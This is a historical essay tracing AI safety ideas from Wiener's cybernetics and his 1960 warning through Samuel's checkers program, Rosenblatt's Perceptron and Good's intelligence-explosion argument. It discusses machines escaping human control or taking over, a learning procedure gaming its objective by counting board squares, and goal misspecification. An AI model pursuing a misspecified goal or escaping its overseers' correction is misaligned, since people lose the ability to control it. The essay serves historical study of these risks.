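# How worry about autonomous machines became the field of AI safety, from the 1960s to deep learning

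## What did people mean by an autonomous machine around 1960?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which are computer systems that do things that seem to need intelligence when people do them. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making these systems pursue what people intend. The name "AI safety" came into general use only in the 2010s, but the worries behind it are older. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a fast learning machine might pursue a purpose its makers did not really want. A few years later the British statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would far surpass human intelligence. At the time, the best learning machines played board games or sorted simple shapes.

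An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions based on its inputs and internal rules, without a person approving each step. Writers around 1960 more often spoke of automata, servomechanisms or learning machines, by which they meant anything from a household thermostat to a program that could beat its author at checkers. The simplest only corrected their errors, while more advanced ones also changed their own rules based on results.

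### Feedback and cybernetics

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) used the thermostat as an example of control with no human in the loop. When the house is colder than the set temperature, the thermostat opens a damper or sends more oil to the furnace, and when the house is too warm, it cuts the fuel. The resulting temperature then determines its next action. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. Wiener added that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing violently.

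Wiener had come to the subject through a harder problem. During the Second World War he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to help anti-aircraft gunners. A plane flying at 150 metres a second covers three kilometres during a shell's twenty-second flight, so the gun has to fire at a place the plane has not yet reached. The pilot will probably zigzag once the first shell bursts, so the gunner can't rely on extending the plane's course in a straight line. But Wiener explained that the pilot's freedom is limited. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the aircraft, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. Flight paths therefore have statistical regularities. Wiener and Bigelow looked for a way to use these to predict a plane's position from its recent path with the smallest possible average squared error.

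This gave the predictor two kinds of memory. It used the last few moments of a flight to forecast where the plane was going, and the statistics of many flights to determine how to make the forecast. In the 1961 second edition of his book, Wiener pointed out that a computer could gather those statistics itself and adjust the predictor accordingly, which would make it a learning machine.

The predictor had little success as a weapon. Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved flight, and Pickering says in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success. The predictor mattered because it shaped how Wiener thought about people. A gunner and a pilot were both parts of the system, so he needed a description that covered them as well as the machinery. The historian Peter Galison, whom Najafi (2003) interviewed for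 the magazine *Cabinet*, has traced how the predictor became Wiener's model of the enemy's mind and then of human feedback generally.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, with Wiener and Bigelow, turned this into a definition of purpose that a machine could meet. A clock's behaviour has no purpose in their sense, even though its maker had one, because the clock runs in an orderly way but toward no final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, because it steers by its remaining distance from the target. They studied only outward behaviour and took no position on whether a torpedo wants anything.

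Rosenblueth and colleagues were just as interested in how a feedback loop goes wrong. Suppose a machine chases a moving light and overshoots. The error signal pushes it back harder the other way, so it overshoots by more each time, until it misses the light altogether. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

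Engineers had used feedback in steam-engine governors since the eighteenth century. According to Pickering, cybernetics added the claim that the same analysis applied to machines, animals and people, and then, in Wiener's 1948 book, a theory of the information that has to flow around the feedback loop. Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for steersman.

### Arthur Samuel's checkers program

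A thermostat never changes how it corrects the temperature. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent his spare time for some years on a program that adjusted its own way of playing checkers. He described it in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

To choose a move, the program listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It looked at least three moves ahead, and up to twenty where captures were pending. It could not search to the end of the game because, by Samuel's estimate, that would mean considering around 10⁴⁰ choices. Instead, it scored each position where it stopped, using a weighted sum of features such as the difference in pieces or in freedom to move. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the branch with the lowest score and that it would itself pick the branch with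 the highest, and played the move with the best resulting score.

The learning lay in the weights. Here is a simplified case with three features, each measured as the machine's standing minus the opponent's. Give pieces a weight of 10, mobility a weight of 2 and control of the centre a weight of 1. In some position the sides have equal pieces, the machine is 3 ahead on mobility and 2 behind in the centre:

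score = (10 × 0) + (2 × 3) + (1 × −2) = 4

The program plays its move and the opponent replies. Looking ahead from the new position, the program now calculates a score of 9. The earlier position was apparently better than its score of 4 implied, by a difference of 5, which Samuel called delta. The program therefore gives more weight to mobility, which had counted in its favour, and less to the centre, which had counted against it. If the weight for mobility rises to 3 and the weight for the centre falls to 0.5, the old position scores 9 − 1 = 8, much closer to the new score of 9. When delta is negative, the program adjusts the weights in the opposite direction.

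Samuel's procedure was less direct. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and used those correlations to set the weights in powers of two. It used 16 of 38 features at a time, moving weak ones to the bottom of a reserve list and replacing them with others from that list. The weight on pieces stayed fixed.

Samuel saw something circular in this method, because the program had only its own score to judge that score by. He answered that looking ahead makes the quality of the score matter less. A crude measure that is nearly useless for comparing two moves can still show which player has gained over a longer stretch of play.

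To get enough practice, the program played against itself as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to get it unstuck. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play improved from extremely poor to what Samuel reported as "better-than-average". The learning was erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and the opponent's blunders distorted the program's evaluation of its own position. An early mistake in the timing of the updates produced oscillations, which Samuel compared to an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. After some repairs, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6.

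Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed it. But a person had to write the 1959 program's list of features, and Samuel knew of no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. In 1967, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters. His method is an ancestor of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that increase a numerical reward.

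### Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that could work without such a list. His Perceptron was an early neural network, in which simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. The hardware version, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed, largely random wiring connected the sensors to a layer of "association" units, each of which switched on when it received enough signal. Adjustable connections linked these to the response units, which produced the machine's answer.

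Suppose the task is to tell squares from triangles, and a positive total at the response unit means "square". When the operator shows the machine a square, three association units switch on, with connection strengths of 0.5, −1 and −0.2. The total is −0.7, so the machine answers "triangle". Under the error-correction rule, it then adds a fixed amount, say 1, to each active connection. The strengths become 1.5, 0 and 0.8, and the same picture now gives 2.3, the right answer. If the machine had classified a triangle as a square, it would have subtracted that amount instead. After a correct answer it changes nothing. Mathematicians soon proved that if any setting of the connections sorts all the training examples correctly, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections, but for some tasks no such setting exists, given the fixed wiring that feeds the association units.

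Samuel thought that random networks like Rosenblatt's ought to lead to general-purpose learning machines eventually, but not for a long time. Someone had compared the digital computer to a flatworm's nervous system, and Samuel wrote in a footnote that extending the comparison to these networks would be unfair to the worm. His own approach needed a new program for each task, but it worked on the computers he had.

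Over the long run the networks did better than he expected. Deep learning, the dominant method in AI since about 2012, trains neural networks with many layers of adjustable connections, while the Perceptron had only one. Like the Perceptron, these networks are hard to interpret. A person can read Samuel's list and see that the program values mobility, but can usually learn very little from a single connection strength in a network.

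### Older ideas about machines taking over

People had imagined far more capable machines long before anyone could build them. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler argued, at least partly in jest, that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". The machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly because machines would need people for maintenance and reproduction. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and kill nearly all of humanity. Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s gave robots built-in laws that required them,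 in order of priority, not to harm people, to obey people, and to protect themselves. Many of the stories are about how badly those laws can work in practice. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether an automaton could build another at least as complicated as itself. He concluded that it could, above some threshold of complexity, and that its offspring might even be more complicated. Alan Turing, who had helped to found computer science, said in a 1951 talk that once machines could think they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

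### Three worries

These stories and machines raise three worries that are easy to run together, though they call for different remedies.

One worry is that a machine will competently pursue the wrong goal. Samuel noticed a harmless case. He had programmed his checkers player to treat having more pieces than its opponent as good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, it would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving its pieces away. Another of his footnotes describes a subtler failure. The learning procedure tried to make the score of the present position agree with the score a few moves later. A program could achieve that perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has nothing to do with playing well. His program avoided this because the weight on pieces was fixed. In both cases the learning works as designed,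 but the designer has asked for the wrong thing, a problem later writers call goal misspecification.

A different worry is that machines will become more capable than their makers. Butler and Turing both raised it, and Good's argument made it much more precise. It applies even if nobody has made a mistake about goals, but the two worries are worse together, since a mistaken goal is harder to correct in a machine that can outwit its owners. Samuel's program had surpassed him only at checkers. In its full form, the worry is about what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the range of intellectual tasks that people can.

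The remaining worry is that a complex system of machines, operators and procedures can fail because of how its parts interact, even when each part does what its designer specified and no machine is clever or has a wrong goal. Wiener gave the small-scale example of a ship's steering engine. If it responds with too much delay and corrects too strongly, the rudder overshoots further each time until the steering breaks down. He also described a railway signalman who pulls a lever and assumes that the signal has moved, when snow has bent the arm or ice has frozen the switch. Railways dealt with this by running an indicator from each signal and switch back to the signal tower, and by interlocking the levers so that the signalman could not set some of the more disastrous combinations.

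## What did Norbert Wiener warn of, and why did Arthur Samuel disagree?

On 27 December 1959, Wiener gave a lecture on automation at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. *Science* published a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener used checkers programs like Samuel's as evidence that people could lose control of their machines. Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and twenty years later he still thought Wiener's fears were excessive.

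### Wiener's argument

Wiener started with a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People took this to mean that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, and so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take over. Wiener rejected the belief entirely. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

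1. A learning machine can become better at a task than the person who designed it.
2. Machines often act faster than people can work out what they are doing.
3. By the time people notice that something is going wrong, it may therefore be too late to correct it.
4. So anyone who starts a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with needs to be sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose.

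Wiener's evidence for the first claim came from checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, he reported, the learning programs were markedly better than the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". Samuel had lost only the ability to say in advance how his program would play, and could still switch it off whenever he liked. An opponent can beat a program with fixed rules with the same trick over and over, but a learning program may stop losing to it. Wiener expected engineers to build machines that revised their policies at higher and higher levels, with no foreseeable limit, although he thought the brain would stay ahead at some level for a long time. With this sort of programming, designers and operators would lose track of many of the steps by which a machine reached its conclusions.

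Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they could build. But it might take them years or generations, and the machine would have finished its task long before then. He gave the example of a car, which doesn't need to be cleverer than its driver to hit a wall before he can react and brake.

Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may work well, but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position. In the same way, an off switch is little use to an operator who does not know when to press it.

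Wiener illustrated a related problem with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. A boy orders a broom to fetch water while his master is away, and he is about to drown when the master returns. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to look up the spell to stop the broom in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner may go bankrupt from the cost of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. To take invented numbers, suppose a bottle costs 5 cents to make and sells for 6 cents, and customers buy 8,000 a day. If the factory makes 8,000 bottles a day, it earns $480, spends $400 and makes a profit of $80. If it makes its maximum of 10,000, it still earns $480 but spends $500, so it loses $20 a day. After six months the warehouse holds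 about 360,000 unsold bottles, although the factory has performed perfectly by the measure the owner chose.

The boy doesn't know how to stop the flood he sees. The factory owner could stop production on any day but doesn't know that he should. Neither story depends on superhuman speed, and the owner has half a year to check the warehouse.

Speed matters much more in Wiener's military example, in which learning machines help determine when to push the button in a nuclear war. He thought this quite possible. Samuel's program could learn from many games of checkers, but humanity would probably be gone before a machine had learned from enough nuclear wars. Engineers would have to train the machine on war games, so somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the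 country.

Wiener concluded, in his best-known sentence, that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to intervene, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. The warning applies only when people can't intervene, so they can avoid disaster either by stating the purpose correctly or by keeping the ability to step in.

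Wiener had been making a version of this point for more than ten years. In 1949 he wrote an essay at the request of The New York Times, which asked for revisions but did not run it. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the essay's prediction that machines would do what people asked of them and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

Wiener also made a different argument in the *Science* article, based on slavery. He observed that slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. In ancient Rome, he supposed, a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a less intelligent master. He concluded that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines improved. This is the weakest part of the article, because a Greek slave had wants of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener gave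 no reason to think that a checkers program or a bottle factory would have any.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel published his refutation on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. He was defending the belief that Wiener had begun by rejecting.

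Samuel admitted that a machine can seem to have intentions. He thought these were either the programmer's own intentions, specified in advance, or subsidiary intentions that the machine derived from them by following the programmer's rules. For example, Samuel wanted his checkers program to win. It came to favour moves that gave it more mobility, which he had not directly told it to do, but it learned to do so through a procedure he had written.

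Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Two leading AI researchers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, would not have found the second belief absurd. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune*, reported their view that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program people at birth and experience does the rest.

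### Does the reply answer the warning?

The claim that nothing comes out which has not gone in is only partly right, because it can mean two things. It may mean that a program's instructions and inputs determine what it does, which is true of Samuel's program, or that the programmer foresaw what it would do, which is false. Wiener drew this distinction in his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He agreed that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all of its new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently.

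The bottle factory also needs no will to bankrupt its owner; it does so by following its instructions at every step. The intention he specified was maximum production, and keeping the line running and ordering more glass are subsidiary intentions in exactly Samuel's sense. Samuel's own example of "give-away" checkers is similar. His premise that machines only carry out instructions is compatible with Wiener's main warning, and is arguably the reason for it.

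Wiener did not think machines had wills either. In a 1952 paper, which Samuel (1981) later quoted, he wrote that the danger lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in an independent will. His talk of slaves and of machines dominating people made this easy to forget, and here Samuel's objection was fair, because anyone who says a machine could rebel like a slave needs to explain where its reasons for rebelling would come from.

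Samuel was also right to resist exaggerated accounts of what the machines could do. In an essay from about the same time, Wiener wrote that checkers programs already played better than a master until the end game. As late as 1967, Samuel reported that his much improved program could not outplay masters. The AI researcher Papert (1968) discussed Wiener's essay in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, while defending his field against the charge that it oversold its results. He thought Wiener's remarks about game programs hardly mattered, because Wiener was not a leader in that kind of AI.

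Samuel's position also has a moral advantage. If a machine's intentions come from people, then people are responsible for the harm it does and can't blame the computer. Wiener agreed that people are responsible, and this became one of his main themes in the last years of his life.

### How Wiener developed the warning

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew partly out of lectures that Wiener gave in 1962. In it he returned to "The Monkey's Paw", a W. W. Jacobs story he had used in *Science*. A father uses a wish-granting talisman to ask for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then tells him that the son has died in an accident there and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. Wiener wrote that magic is dangerous because it is literal-minded, and he expected automation to be dangerous in the same way, especially when the machines could learn. For example, a programmer who wants their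 own side to survive a war game has to include its survival in the program's definition of victory.

Wiener also argued that a badly stated wish is most dangerous when no one can inspect the machine until it has finished. People usually reach their goals by feedback, comparing their progress with what they expected, and they can turn back if they don't like what they find. If engineers build that feedback into such a machine, people lose the chance to turn back. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

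Wiener thought that to state the purpose correctly, the designers of a goal-seeking machine would have to foresee every step of the process, instead of looking a little way ahead and adjusting as difficulties came up. Fail-safe design could not replace this foresight, since it is of very little use against a danger that nobody has recognised. Engineers can make a pump break down by emptying itself instead of exploding because they already know that pumps can explode.

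This helps explain why the book's practical proposals keep a person involved. For machine translation, Wiener suggested a check in which one machine translates a text from English into Danish, another translates it back, and a person who knows English judges whether the result still matches the original. He did not believe that linguists could write rules good enough for a machine to do the judging, so he proposed that an expert translator act as critic and teach the machine by exercises, as a schoolteacher does. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose. He also wanted a person involved in medical diagnosis, where he expected a machine with a closed, permanent policy to cause many deaths sooner or later.

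A human critic suits translation and diagnosis, where there is usually time to check an answer before anyone acts on it. It helps much less when a machine has to act within minutes or seconds, as a weapons computer might. For that case, Wiener mostly advised against letting the machine make the decision.

Wiener was scathing about the people who wanted to hand decisions over to machines, whom he called gadget worshipers. He thought many of them admired machines partly as a way to escape responsibility. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that no one has to know that he fired a fatal shot.

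Wiener put this more bluntly in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964. Asked whether computers might one day get the upper hand, he said that there was definitely such a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". He thought people either did not understand what they could safely leave to machines or were too lazy or cowardly to make decisions themselves. If machines turned out smarter than people, he said, the result would be suicide rather than assassination. He considered robots taking over the earth to be science fiction, unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". He estimated that people used computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases.

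He had no doubt that someone was already considering how a learning machine might decide when to launch a nuclear attack. He thought this was foolish. He believed governments needed machines that would instead predict the consequences of an attack under many different circumstances and show when not to launch one.

Asked about halting automation, Wiener said that nobody could undo the knowledge that computers were possible, but that people could still decide not to use a particular machine. The magazine put the same question to Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fano said that trying to stop computers was like trying to stop a river, and that it made more sense to build dams. He also compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. That comparison doesn't fit a machine that keeps working after its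 owner has left, as the bottle factory more or less does.

Wiener died in March 1964, a few weeks after the interview.

### The debate in the press

Newspapers quickly picked up the dispute and made it cruder. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces an article about Wiener headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil", though he had not called machines evil. It also reproduces a 1960 article in which IBM experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat. In 1961 the humorist Felicia Lamport published a poem, "A Sigh for Cybernetics", about thinking machines so disobedient that scientists fear they will "make mincemeat of Wieners".

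The historian Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, connects this interest to the spread of automation. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Wiener's warning reached many people who had a more immediate worry, that such machines would take their jobs.

Burck's October 1964 article in *Fortune* separated the fears more carefully. He thought the fear of mass unemployment was wrong. That left the fears that computers would become intelligent enough to make people feel inferior, and that people would let computers make moral and social decisions for them.

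Burck relied mainly on Samuel on the question of intelligence. Samuel expected that within about twenty years businessmen would discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. He also thought that programs would one day get machines to change their own rules, program other machines, and even design and build more powerful ones. But he insisted that a machine could do none of this until a person had shown it how, and that the person would need an even better understanding to do so. He therefore expected people to stay in control.

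He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate by others that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents per brain cell and 1 cent per connection. That total seems to be a mistake, because his article gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices.

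Samuel's deeper reason for confidence was his belief that people could build a mechanical brain only by understanding how thinking works, and that their control over it would grow with their understanding. This is probably his main disagreement with Wiener. Samuel's optimism is reasonable if building a capable machine requires understanding it. But his own program already gave some cause for doubt, since it settled on weights he had not chosen and then beat him. Rosenblatt's Perceptron gave more, because its correction rule could find a working set of connections without anyone understanding them. The same is true of the methods that train today's much larger neural networks.

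Burck turned to the psychologist Ulric Neisser on the fear that people would hand over their decisions to computers. Neisser worried that computers pursue one thing at a time, whereas human thinking serves many motives at once. This is harmless in a technical problem with a simple test of success, but it matters a great deal in military, economic or moral decisions. People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unforeseen circumstances, but a computer could deal only with situations its programmer had thought of.

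David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had made similar points in *Science*. They gave the example of a computer that plots a highway's route from physical factors alone and ignores how ugly the result will be. They also worried that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to decide anything. They urged caution until people better understood what they wanted from the machines.

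Burck thought this one-sided because it was based on supposition rather than experience. He wrote that military experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that most computers belonged to businesses, where a company that left its judgement to a machine would soon lose out to smarter competitors. That answer works fairly well for the bottle factory, because other bottle makers would survive and learn from the owner's bankruptcy, but it helps little with nuclear war, which might leave no one to learn from the mistake. Burck conceded that only fools would ignore the warnings altogether.

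### Samuel's view in the 1980s

In early 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani sent Samuel some material for comment, including Wiener's 1952 paper on the future of automatic machinery. Samuel replied that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it hard to write a satisfactory review. He liked the 1952 paper, calling it level-headed, but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and gave the 1960 article as an example. Samuel thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified and that computers had done a great deal of good. He also complained that people who shared the outlook of the 1952 paper were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

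That complaint does not really fit Wiener, who had spent his last years blaming people for leaving too much to machines. The record up to 1981 was also a limited test of his warning, which was about learning machines that act on important matters before anyone can correct them. Computers had been useful, and no war machine had destroyed its own country to win on points, but there were still very few machines of the kind Wiener had warned about.

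In 1984, Samuel was more generous when he commented on three articles about automation that Wiener had written in the early 1950s. The articles dealt mainly with factories, jobs and exaggerated claims about computers. Samuel thought that some of Wiener's fears had not come true, but he allowed that this might be because Wiener had warned people in time.

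## How did I. J. Good arrive at the intelligence explosion?

Samuel was confident because he believed that nobody could build a mechanical brain without understanding how thinking works. I. J. Good had questioned that assumption in December 1958, in a lecture at a laboratory of IBM, Samuel's employer. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good suggested that engineers might be able to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. If they succeeded, he wrote at the end, a good enough machine could design a better one, and he expected an "explosion" to follow.

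Good worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, and the film-maker Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they were already discussing intelligent machines then. Good later traced the idea of explosive progress to a remark he published in a statistics journal in 1951. Von Neumann had come close to the idea even earlier in his work on automata that build other automata. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes lectures from 1949 in which von Neumann spoke of a "critical size" and an "explosive" process. Good used both expressions in 1959, though he may have come to them independently.

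### The 1959 report on perceptrons

Much of the IBM report is about Rosenblatt's Perceptron, whose results did not impress Good. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and had not yet properly reported his experiments. The first contribution Good credited him with was choosing a good name, which had brought publicity and a $100,000 grant.

But Good liked the idea of training a large, partly random network. He thought the brain had an advantage over the computers of the time because it does a great deal of work in parallel. A random network might also contain useful connections that a careful designer would have left out. He guessed that efficient intelligent machines would eventually combine such a network with an ordinary computer.

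He also defined learning in a way that could be applied repeatedly. An organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching that aim. It shows "learning of type II" if it also improves its way of improving the procedure, and so on. Samuel's checkers program learned only in the first sense, since it changed its weights by a rule that Samuel had written. Good added that an automaton able to recognise a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so improve without anyone training it.

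A few pages later, Good described the explosion, starting with a machine costing perhaps $100 million, which its owners would use to design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He published this advice six months before Wiener's lecture in Chicago, but it was only one sentence, and he did not explain how to give machines that aim.

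Good also worried about how quickly the change might come. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a critical size, so the world might go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore thought it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989.

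### The 1962 essay

Good filled in the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a 1962 collection that he edited. He began with a saying he had often heard at computing conferences, that a computer will do only what its program tells it to, except when it goes wrong. This was roughly Samuel's reply to Wiener, and Good thought it was becoming less convincing. Programs had proved theorems, and he considered some of their proofs better than the ones the programmers would have thought of. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image.

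Good thought the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had been human for only about a million of them. He therefore expected that anyone who could build the lizard could probably build the baby, at many times the expense, and that a baby Newton would then cost only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. How long evolution took is weak evidence of what engineers will find difficult, but Good had little other reason to expect the last steps to be cheap.

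Some critics said that machines could not have motives because they felt neither pleasure nor pain. Good answered that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. He also saw that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Good was optimistic about the politics. He wanted there eventually to be only one ultraintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If the first two were American and Russian, he supposed they would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge into one. He guessed all this would happen in 1978.

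Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, machines would be extremely useful for translation and for finding information, but most of their music and poetry would seem uninspired. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can become too large.

### The 1965 argument

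The best-known version, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), appeared in *Advances in Computers*. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Good set out to make the brain less mysterious with a theory of how groups of neurons work together. He based the theory on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that the brain represents things by assemblies of cells, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

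Good said in a 1996 interview, which Barrat cites, that work on neural networks had moved him to write the paper. His 1951 remark shows that he had thought about explosive progress before the Perceptron existed, but neural networks gave him a plausible way to build the first machine, since they might learn to do things nobody knew how to program.

The argument itself takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
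2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The third step follows from the first two, and it makes one further improvement likely. If people managed to build the first machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one. But Good's argument needs the improvements to continue and to stay large, and his definition doesn't guarantee this. The second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third only slightly better than the second. Good therefore went too far when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

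Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often leave out the paper's opening sentence and a condition at the end of the argument. The paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat takes this to mean that only better thinking could save humanity from problems such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. According to the condition, the machine will be the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

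These two parts conflict, because building the machine early leaves less time to make sure it is docile. The condition is also partly circular. People can trust a machine's advice on how to control it only if it is already under control to some extent. Wiener had said that people who could not interfere with a machine should be sure of its purpose before they started it. Good thought they might start with a machine that was merely cooperative and have it help them work out how to control it.

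Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to a passage quoted on organism.earth. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

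### Why everything turns on the returns

A simple model shows how much the argument depends on what happens after the first redesign. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 units of intelligence and that each later one adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. If *r* is 1.5, they are 10, 15, 22.5 and so on. For any *r* other than 1, the total gain after *n* redesigns is

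total = 10 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

| *r* | Gain from the tenth redesign | Total gain after ten | Total gain if redesigns never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 19.98 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 23.6 | 159 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 384 | 1,133 | no limit |

All five machines improve themselves with every redesign. When *r* is 0.5, though, the total never exceeds 20 units. When *r* is 1.5, it reaches about 1,133 after ten rounds. Good's argument therefore requires more than a machine that can improve itself. Each improvement must make the next one at least as large, and an explosion requires *r* to be above 1.

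The model is crude, because nobody has a unit of intelligence that would make these numbers meaningful, and *r* need not stay the same. Suppose the second redesign adds 1.5 times as much as the first, the third adds 1.4 times as much as the second, and the ratio keeps falling by 0.1 each round. The total is then about 255 after ten rounds and levels off at about 274. This would be an explosion only for a while, but it could still leave people far behind.

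In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the size of these returns the main question. He called them "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a machine improves when it applies its improved abilities to itself. He distinguished this from a general speed-up of the economy, which could happen without any machine being smarter than people. He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's statement of the assumption Good needed, that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

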